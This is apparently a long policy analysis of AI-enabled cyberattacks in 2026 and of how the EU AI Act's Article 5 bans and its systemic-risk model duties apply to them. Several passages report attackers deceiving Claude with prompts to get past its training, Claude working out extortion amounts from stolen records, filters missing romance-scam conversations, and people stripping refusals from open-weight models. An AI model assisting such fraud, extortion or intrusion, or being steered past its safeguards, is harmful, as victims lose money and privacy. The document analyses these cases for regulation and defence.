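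The studies conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic mostly recorded what people asked Claude to do and how much it helped, while Talos could often see the results. A beginner can therefore look almost as dangerous as an expert in Anthropic's data and still achieve little in practice. Talos has stronger evidence on results, though from few cases, and neither study shows what the same people would have managed without AI. Miessler's tracker can't settle the question either, because it records how much of the attack AI carried out, not how skilled the attacker was.

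Ready-made tools could help newcomers more than better models alone would. Miessler also keeps an index of 154 openly available programs that connect AI agents to hacking tools. He found that 26 groups of attackers had used 14 of them in real operations, and he links seven of the programs to confirmed breaches. Someone who downloads one of these programs doesn't need the engineering skill the espionage group used to build its own system, but may still be unable to interpret the agents' output.

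So far, there is better evidence that AI makes attacks faster than that it lets complete beginners carry them out successfully. There is also good evidence that AI can do the programming for people who already know how to run a fraud, a mailing operation or a set of servers. Such people are much more common than expert hackers, so this could add many attackers. Anthropic's data ends in March 2026 and Talos published its analysis in August, so neither covers the models released that autumn, which may have made attacks easier for beginners.

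### Speed and attack volume in 2026

The best-known measure of speed is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89%, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), a machine-written summary. The average isn't limited to intruders who used AI, so it can't show how much time AI saved them.

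Attackers may also have more flaws to exploit. THE Journal reports that Palo Alto Networks built an autonomous research system that found and confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects. The search took two months, and only 0.6% of the flaws had been reported before. These are a security company's discoveries, not attacks, and its customers benefit if developers repair the flaws in time. But criminals with similar systems could find the same flaws. The studies THE Journal covers also found that attackers are exploiting weaknesses faster than before.

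The number of attacks seems to have risen sharply in October 2026, which security specialists call "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases. The results appear in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026):

| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
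| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times the figure for October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
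| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Same as October 2025 |

On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. This is good evidence that the firm had run out of staff, but rejected requests are a poor measure of the number of attacks. A victim that one firm turns away will call another, so several firms may count the same break-in. The firms also have an incentive to report an increase because they sell protection against attacks, though the two that reported no increase had the same incentive.

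Damage may not have risen as much as the number of incidents. Rapid7 said the number of severe incidents stayed level while minor intrusions increased. If 10 of every 100 incidents were severe a year earlier, a 41% rise in the total would leave about 7 in every 100 severe. Sophos handled no more incidents than before but billed 23% more hours, so its cases may have become harder to investigate.

Financial losses are even harder to compare, because a few huge thefts can dominate the total. On the day Sygnia was turning victims away, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to more than a quarter of all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI has published AI-related losses for only one year, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

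Criminals may also have had trouble keeping up. Sygnia's chief executive said that when an American firm tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with the lack of evidence that agents handle negotiation and payment. If a gang's agents break into more companies than its members can extort, its income won't rise in proportion to its break-ins.

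### Whether AI caused the increase

Experts told Reuters that freely available agent tools had made hackers far more effective. The timing fits that claim, and firms in several countries saw incidents increase at about the same time. But most of the firms' figures cover incidents of every kind, so they don't show how many involved AI. Rapid7 described its increase as part of a year-long rise, which suggests at least some of the growth began well before October.

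Defenders' use of AI also created work that month. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes response teams struggling with attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms at once, so their exhaustion does not prove that successful attacks rose as much as their workload.

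Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticises commentators for blurring such distinctions. His example is an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus that listed a rise in AI agents accessing bank accounts alongside cyberattacks in Japan that the government thought might involve AI. An agent that logs in to a bank account may be working for the account's owner rather than a thief.

Proof that an attacker used AI doesn't show that AI caused the attack. Talos studied a Turkish speaker who secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. The attacker used AI throughout their servers, but the recovered conversations contain no direct link between AI and the tools behind the scheme. A tracker could easily list such a case as an AI-enabled attack.

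A count of incidents also can't separate the two explanations of what agents do, because the total can rise with more attackers, more attempts by each, or a higher success rate. To tell these apart, response firms would have to record who was behind each attack, how skilled they were, and any evidence of AI use. Investigators often can't identify the attacker, and an agent running on the attacker's own computer may leave the victim with no sign that AI was involved.

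## When malicious use is a prohibited practice under Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain AI practices and carries the Act's highest fines. It does not mention hacking, fraud or extortion, so a criminal who uses an agent breaches it only if the crime also involves a banned practice. The relevant practices are manipulating people in a way that harms them, exploiting vulnerable people, and making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

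The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* explain how the European Commission interprets the bans on manipulation and exploitation. They came out on 4 February 2025, before lawmakers added the ban on sexual images. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that whether a practice is prohibited depends on the facts of each case.

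### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban then has four elements:

1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distortion:** the techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
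3. **Decision:** the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. **Harm:** the decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also lists four conditions, but it counts the supply or use of the system as one and combines the distortion and the decision into another. Under either list, all the conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the person's behaviour, to the harm.

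Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice, and fraudsters have little need for them. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice by exploiting a person's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances, and they can work even when the person notices. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One of the European Commission's examples is a scam in which a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to impersonate the victim's friend or relative.

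The ban can apply even if nobody intended the deception, because a system can learn to deceive in training. However, a chatbot that only gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in appropriate safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health or elections. Labelling a voice or chatbot as artificial makes deception less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, a voice agent could disclose that it is automated and still falsely claim to be calling from a particular bank.

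The distortion must be substantial. To assess this, the European Commission uses a test from EU consumer law, which asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, an authority can look at the particular victim instead. The consumer-law test isn't statistical, so a fraudster couldn't escape the ban just by showing that most people ignored the message. This matters for phishing, which can succeed even if only a small share of recipients respond. A scam can also breach the ban without having had its effect, for example if a bank stops the payment.

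The third element is usually easy to show in fraud cases, since people don't knowingly invest in companies that don't exist, but harder to show in advertising or politics, where people might have made the same choice anyway.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Act sets no minimum sum. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. Security training that imitates phishing falls outside the ban because, although it deceives people, it isn't likely to cause significant harm.

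Political influence campaigns may often not meet Article 5's requirement of significant harm. The European Commission treats damage to society as something that can add to harm to people, rather than as a main type of harm. If a fake news story changes how someone votes, an authority would still have to identify significant harm to a person or group. That would be easier if the story incited violence against a minority.

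### The ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. As with manipulation, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But the ban doesn't require deception or any other particular technique. An authority also doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the people the ban protects are already less able to defend themselves.

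The European Commission explains the three grounds as follows:

- **Age** covers children under 18 and older people. Some older people have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with technology, and the Commission names personalised scams and deceptive investment schemes among the practices that exploit this.
- **Disability** covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. One example is a system that finds women and girls with disabilities online and grooms them for sexual abuse.
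- **Social or economic situation** covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, among others. Temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely.

Romance fraud often exploits loneliness, which the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover. An agent that exploits a lonely 40-year-old can still breach the ban on manipulation.

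If both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the scheme's dominant aspect. A scheme that would work on anyone falls under Article 5(1)(a), and one that targets a protected group because of its vulnerability falls under Article 5(1)(b).

### Three attacks compared

The table applies the manipulation ban to three invented attacks:

- **Romance scam:** an agent poses as a romantic partner to people over 70 and steers them to a fake investment site.
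- **Server break-in:** an agent enters a company's server through an outdated program and copies customer records, without contacting anyone.
- **Extortion:** an agent reads a victim's stolen bank records, works out what they can afford, and threatens to publish their private files unless they pay.

| Element | Romance scam | Server break-in | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Present: false identity | Absent | Disputed: the threat is open and may be true |
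| Distortion | Present | Absent | Disputed: the victim may be well informed |
| Decision | Present | Absent | Present if the victim pays |
| Harm | Present for large losses, disputed for small ones | Possible, but not through anyone's distorted behaviour | Present for a large payment |
| Result | Breach | No breach | Uncertain |

### The romance scam

The romance scam closely resembles the Commission's examples. If the gang chose older people because it expected them to be easier to deceive, the exploitation ban fits best. An authority would then have to link the scam to a vulnerability that comes from age, but a mentally sharp 75-year-old might have fallen for it for reasons unrelated to age. If the gang wrote to people of all ages, the manipulation ban would apply instead.

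Article 5(1)(a) concerns techniques that the AI system itself deploys, but how much of the deceiving the system must do is less clear. An agent that holds the conversation under a false name clearly deploys such a technique. A tool that translates or polishes a scammer's messages may not, because the scammer decides what to say. Up to 2025, workers in the Southeast Asian scam compounds mostly used AI to translate or polish messages.

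Some scams fall in between, with an agent building trust for weeks before a person takes over to ask for money. The ban probably still covers the agent, since the European Commission asks only for a plausible causal link and the victim pays because of the trust the agent built.

A court could decide either way on whether Article 5 prohibits a fraud that causes many people small losses. A network of fake dating apps might, for example, take €20 from each of 10,000 people, or €200,000 in total. The Commission says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, but it also treats the number of people affected as relevant, and it doesn't explain which consideration should prevail.

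In the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an agent deceived volunteers for a week but only asked them to install a harmless app, so the experiment would not have breached the ban.

### The server break-in

The break-in falls outside the bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), however much damage it does, because they protect people's behaviour and an exploit acts on a server. Deceiving the agent, as the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign deceived Claude, does not change this, because the ban on deception applies to AI systems that deceive people.

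The answer can change, even for a theft of the same data, if the agent gets in by phishing an employee rather than through an outdated program. An employee who types a password into a fake login page takes a decision they would not have taken had they known who sent the link. The harm can fall on someone other than the employee, such as a patient whose medical records the attacker publishes. It is less clear whether a loss to the company alone counts, because Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a "person", but the European Commission describes the bans as protecting natural persons, meaning human beings.

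### The extortion message

A ransom note usually states its demand openly, and if the attacker really holds the files, it deceives nobody. An authority would therefore have to call it manipulative rather than deceptive. The European Commission's definition of manipulation is wide enough to allow this, since it covers both influence that people notice but can't resist and the exploitation of a person's circumstances. The Commission also lists coercion among the crimes that the bans aim to prevent. But it says that manipulation is mostly covert and that authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because the fines are so high.

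The second element is harder to establish because Article 5(1)(a) refers to an informed decision. The attacker has taken away the victim's free choice, but the victim may know exactly which files the attacker has, how much the attacker wants in return for silence and what will happen if they refuse. The Commission's phrase "informed and autonomous decisions" would help an authority establish this element, but the word "autonomous" doesn't appear in the ban itself.

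False threats fit the ban more easily. If the agent claims to hold files it never stole, the victim pays because of a lie, and all four elements are probably present.

Tailoring an extortion demand to the victim's finances doesn't by itself breach the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b). In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude read financial records to work out how much the victims could pay, but having money isn't a vulnerability. It's also unclear whether the victims' losses count, because they were organisations. An agent that looked for people deep in debt and used their fear of creditors would come much closer to a breach, because heavy debt can count as a vulnerability and Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require that a person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired.

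### Crime and the exclusion for personal use

A gang can't rely on the Act's exclusion for personal, non-professional use, since regularly making money from an activity makes it professional. On the European Commission's reading, a lone harasser who neither seeks nor gains any economic benefit can't rely on it either. The Commission treats "personal" and "non-professional" as separate requirements, and says that crime is never purely personal. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection law, can come under the exclusion.

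This reading closes an obvious gap, but it may apply unevenly because criminal law differs between member states. The same act of harassment could bring someone under the Act as a deployer in one country but not in another.

The bans also apply to offenders outside the EU, at least on paper. A scam compound in Myanmar that uses an agent to write to pensioners in Spain is covered because people in the EU receive the agent's output.

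State-backed attackers are a harder case, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission discusses this exclusion with European authorities in mind and doesn't address hostile states. A company that sells a general-purpose agent to the public can't rely on the exclusion, because it also supplies the agent for other purposes.

### When the provider also breaches the ban

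Both the user and the provider can breach Article 5. The European Commission counts any misuse by the user as "use", whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. The ban applies to the user even if the provider's terms forbid the practice, and the Commission expects deployers not to bypass safeguards.

A provider must not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly in such a way. Selling a ready-made romance-scam agent would be the clearest breach, and the seller would be liable even before a buyer had deceived anyone.

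Most of the criminals in the published cases used ordinary models and agents. The Commission expects the providers of such systems to take "effective and verifiable measures" against misuse, as far as the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. Depending on the system, these include:

- safe design and technical safeguards;
- restrictions on what people may use the system for;
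- openness about how the system works, and controls for the user;
- instructions for deployers, including on human oversight;
- terms of use that rule out prohibited practices.

Article 5 also bans emotion recognition at work. In discussing that ban, the Commission adds that a provider should act if it learns that particular customers are misusing its system. Any monitoring must not amount to general surveillance of customers. The same reasoning should apply to a provider that discovers a scam.

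An AI company could hardly argue that romance fraud is unforeseeable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases of it. It could more plausibly argue that romance fraud is difficult to prevent, since safety filters missed the romance-baiting conversations that researchers tested. Under the guidelines, a provider would have a reasonable defence if it looked for customers running many false identities and closed their accounts quickly, but not if it had read these reports and done nothing.

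However, the text of Article 5(1)(a) gives these expectations little support. It doesn't mention safeguards, and the European Commission infers the duty mainly from the words "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A court could read the article more narrowly and hold only the makers of inherently manipulative systems responsible. Providers of the most capable models must also assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but that duty comes from a different part of the Act.

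An open-source licence doesn't exempt an AI system from Article 5. But the article covers AI systems, not models, so a company that publishes only a model's parameters might argue that it hasn't supplied a system. Anyone who adds an interface and tools to the model and releases the result would find that harder to argue.

### Sexual images and sexual extortion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* and Steptoe's *EU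 AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission had not proposed the bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026.

A provider breaches the new bans by supplying a system intended for making such material. It also breaches them if three things are true of a system with another purpose:

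1. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.
2. They can do so without significant technical changes.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental results don't count.

Unlike the manipulation ban, these provisions expressly mention safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, give examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Euronews (2026) reported after the provisional agreement in May that developers of large models would be directly responsible if people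 used their systems to create such images. The final text is less strict. A provider with adequate safeguards doesn't breach the ban merely because one user got around them.

In sexual extortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more images. "Nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked, let the offender make such images from an ordinary photograph. Euronews links these tools to an increase in sexual extortion and blackmail.

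Such cases don't fit the manipulation ban well. The victim knows the image is fake, so it doesn't deceive them, and they may fully understand the threat. Under the new bans, an authority doesn't have to show deception, distorted behaviour or significant harm. The offender commits the breach by using the system to make the image, whether or not a threat follows.

But the new bans cover only the making or manipulation of the material. They don't cover:

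- a threat to publish a real photograph of an adult that the victim once sent;
- a sharper copy of such a photograph, if it shows no more than the original did;
- an agent that only writes the threats;
- a threat to make an image that does not yet exist.

An authority would have to bring these under the older bans. The exploitation ban may apply if the victim is a child, since the European Commission mentions AI systems used to develop strategies for grooming and sexually extorting children.

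*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers for rushing the new bans through and bypassing the AI Act's review procedure. It also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. Only the complaint about exports is relevant to whether the bans will work, because an offender abroad could use an exported tool against someone in Europe.

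### Fines and who imposes them

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and Cuatrecasas notes that the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000, even if it had built its product for fraud, and an order to take the product off the market might hurt it more than the fine.

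National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce most of the bans' applications. Anyone can complain to them. Under the European Union's amending regulation, however, the AI Office has sole responsibility for two groups of providers, with some exceptions in the first:

- those whose AI system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group;
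- those whose AI system is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The AI Office deals with deployers of these systems only if they belong to the same company or group as the provider. If a criminal ran a romance scam through ChatGPT, the AI Office would therefore examine OpenAI's safeguards, and a national authority would deal with the criminal. If the criminal instead used an agent that an independent firm had built on OpenAI's model, the national authority would usually deal with both the firm and the criminal.

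### What the bans add to criminal law

The bans add little against offenders themselves. Fraud, extortion and computer intrusion are already crimes, and people who risk prison are unlikely to worry about an administrative fine. Regulators also can't fine a gang they can't identify, and even if they identify it, the EU's rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence may limit the use of both criminal penalties and administrative fines.

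The bans could still help in some cases. Fraud charges generally require proof of intent, while under Article 5(1)(a) and (b) the system's distorting effect is enough. The European Commission also says the bans can cover harmful practices that aren't crimes under EU or national law.

The better argument for the bans is that they also apply to providers. Criminal law mainly targets people who commit a crime or knowingly help with it, and a company has usually done neither when a stranger misuses its agent. Under Article 5, an authority can act against the supply of a dangerous system, which the Commission considers a way to prevent harm early. The authority can also demand better safeguards from one company instead of pursuing thousands of its users.

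How much Article 5 does to prevent malicious use depends partly on whether the courts accept the Commission's view that ordinary providers must guard against manipulation. Even if they do, Article 5 will not cover agents that break into networks without deceiving anyone. The AI Act's main requirements for preventing that kind of misuse are in its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk.

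## Which models carry the systemic-risk duties

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Article 53 applies to every provider and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Providers of models that Article 51 classifies as having systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and, under Article 55, assess and reduce the dangers their models create.

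### What every model provider must do

The Act's definition of a GPAI model has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a language model with a billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) typically takes about that many operations. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much computing its training took. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

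Under Article 53, a provider must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was tested and with what results, and give it to the authorities on request;
2. give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own systems;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the first two duties have much to do with misuse. A firm that builds an agent needs to know what the model can do before deciding which tools to connect to it, and the authorities may learn of a dangerous ability from the test results. But Article 53 doesn't require anyone to prevent misuse, so a provider could record that its model writes convincing phishing emails, change nothing, and still comply.

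### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

A GPAI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission confirms that this standard is not fixed. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer be, even though it can help a criminal just as much as before.

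The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

A model below the threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, and the duties apply as soon as it does. However, under the 2025 guidelines, its provider doesn't have to notify anyone unless the model is a modified version of one that already had those capabilities. Providers of models below the threshold therefore have little reason to report such capabilities, and the Commission would have to discover them itself.

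### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

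6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

This is above the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. A provider can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, ran at half that speed, they would finish the same training in about 28 days.

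The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold despite the model's size.

The total also includes later training, such as fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If the 100-billion-parameter model were trained on only 15 trillion tokens, its total would start at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and further training could push it over the threshold. The European Commission treats later versions by the same provider as the same model, so the provider has to keep adding the computation used to train them.

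The total excludes some computing, including safety tests, experiments that only taught the developers something, and the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of an existing one. A distilled model can gain much of its parent's ability without counting the training that produced it, so distillation is an obvious way for a capable model to stay below 10^25.

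### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since providers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The notification gives the figure and the method behind it, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

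When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

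A provider can't avoid classification by citing its model's safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that would be dangerous without its refusals and filters still poses a systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages that risk. This rule makes sense for misuse because the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's training with deceptive prompts.

### Designation, autonomy and tools

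The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, capabilities and number of users. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

These criteria suit agents better than a compute threshold does. An agent that can work through a network for hours is more useful to an intruder than a larger model that only answers questions, and tests on cyber ranges could provide evidence of the difference. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

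The weakness of designation is that the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then, attackers may have been using the model for months, and copies of an open-weight model may be on thousands of computers. For a provider that crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, however, the duties date back to the crossing.

### Whether compute still tracks dangerous capability

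*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on how Anthropic's models have improved. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 research that the Commission cites for its compute formula. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes this to better algorithms and considers training compute insufficient to show what a model can do.

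According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, used the finding to warn that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, which is already the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient, so the recommendation doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

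The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore less likely to miss leading models than a threshold of 10^26 would be. Anthropic hasn't said that any of its leading models took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, but it hasn't published exact figures. The margin above the threshold will also shrink as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 next year and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after.

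Other measures have problems too, including pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But according to Radar Digital, capability tests haven't shown a matching acceleration. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, can explain such gains. A regulator that looked only at pretraining would miss them, while the EU's compute total at least includes the computing used for reinforcement learning.

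No measure of training can predict which tools an attacker will connect to a model, such as the standard hacking tools used in the espionage campaign. Training compute is still a useful early warning because providers can estimate it before the model exists. As training becomes more efficient, however, the Commission will have to rely more on capability tests and designation to identify dangerous models.

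### The open-source exemption

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. If the provider also uses a free and open-source licence and publishes information on the model's design and use, the Act exempts the provider from the first two duties in Article 53. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so their providers have the same duties whether or not they publish the parameters.

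Many open-weight models wouldn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission requires a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. A model would be disqualified if its licence banned commercial use or required companies to get special permission once they had a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for access or require personal data in return, except strictly for security. The licence may forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate, but this is unlikely to deter criminals.

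The open-source exemption is a reasonable way to encourage research, and it excludes the most dangerous models as long as they are correctly classified as posing systemic risk. But if a capable open-weight model is trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, its provider may not have to keep test results for the authorities, even though attackers can run the model without the provider monitoring them.

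### How far open-weight models are behind

In October 2026, Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long ago the best closed models reached open-weight models' current scores. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also covers the gap in cyber abilities.

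| Source | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | Leading models | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, overall scores | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, overall scores | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only in November, so the gap between the two models was about five months. Because of that release date, and because Raschka measured something different, his figure of 93 days doesn't show that the gap in hacking ability has halved since October.

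The gap gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to run without a provider's safeguards. If it stays at four to seven months, then some time in 2027 an open-weight model should match the OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so defenders now have less warning.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

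For the model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations. By the same formula, a modifier would need to train it on almost 7 trillion more tokens to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^19 operations, or 0.0005% of the original amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

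The compute test works badly for misuse, because removing a model's refusals can make it far more dangerous with very little compute. An authority could argue that the test is only indicative and that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk. If that argument succeeded, whoever modified the model would have to notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

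Under the Act, a provider supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity. A gang that keeps a modified model for its own attacks doesn't supply it to anyone, and a hobbyist who uploads one for free may not be acting commercially.

That makes the original provider more important. The Commission justifies its one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But any developer of an open-weight model should expect people to remove its safeguards, so a risk assessment that assumed they would stay in place would be hard to defend.

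### What a provider can do after release

A company that hosts its own model can close an attacker's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI notes that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. The provider can still take down its own download page, stop hosting the model, warn potential victims and withhold the next version, but these steps don't affect existing copies.

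The most useful precautions therefore come before the provider publishes the weights. The provider can test the model with its safeguards removed, give security teams time to prepare, or decide not to publish. It can also offer the model only through its own servers at first. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. An interval like this lets a company see how people misuse the model while it can still stop them, provided that it monitors use and is willing to delay the weights if it finds something serious.

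### Providers outside the EU

Most of the leading models come from the United States and China. The Act applies to their developers once they place a model on the EU market, which includes offering it to EU customers through a website, an app or a cloud service, or uploading it to a public site for download in the EU. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies.

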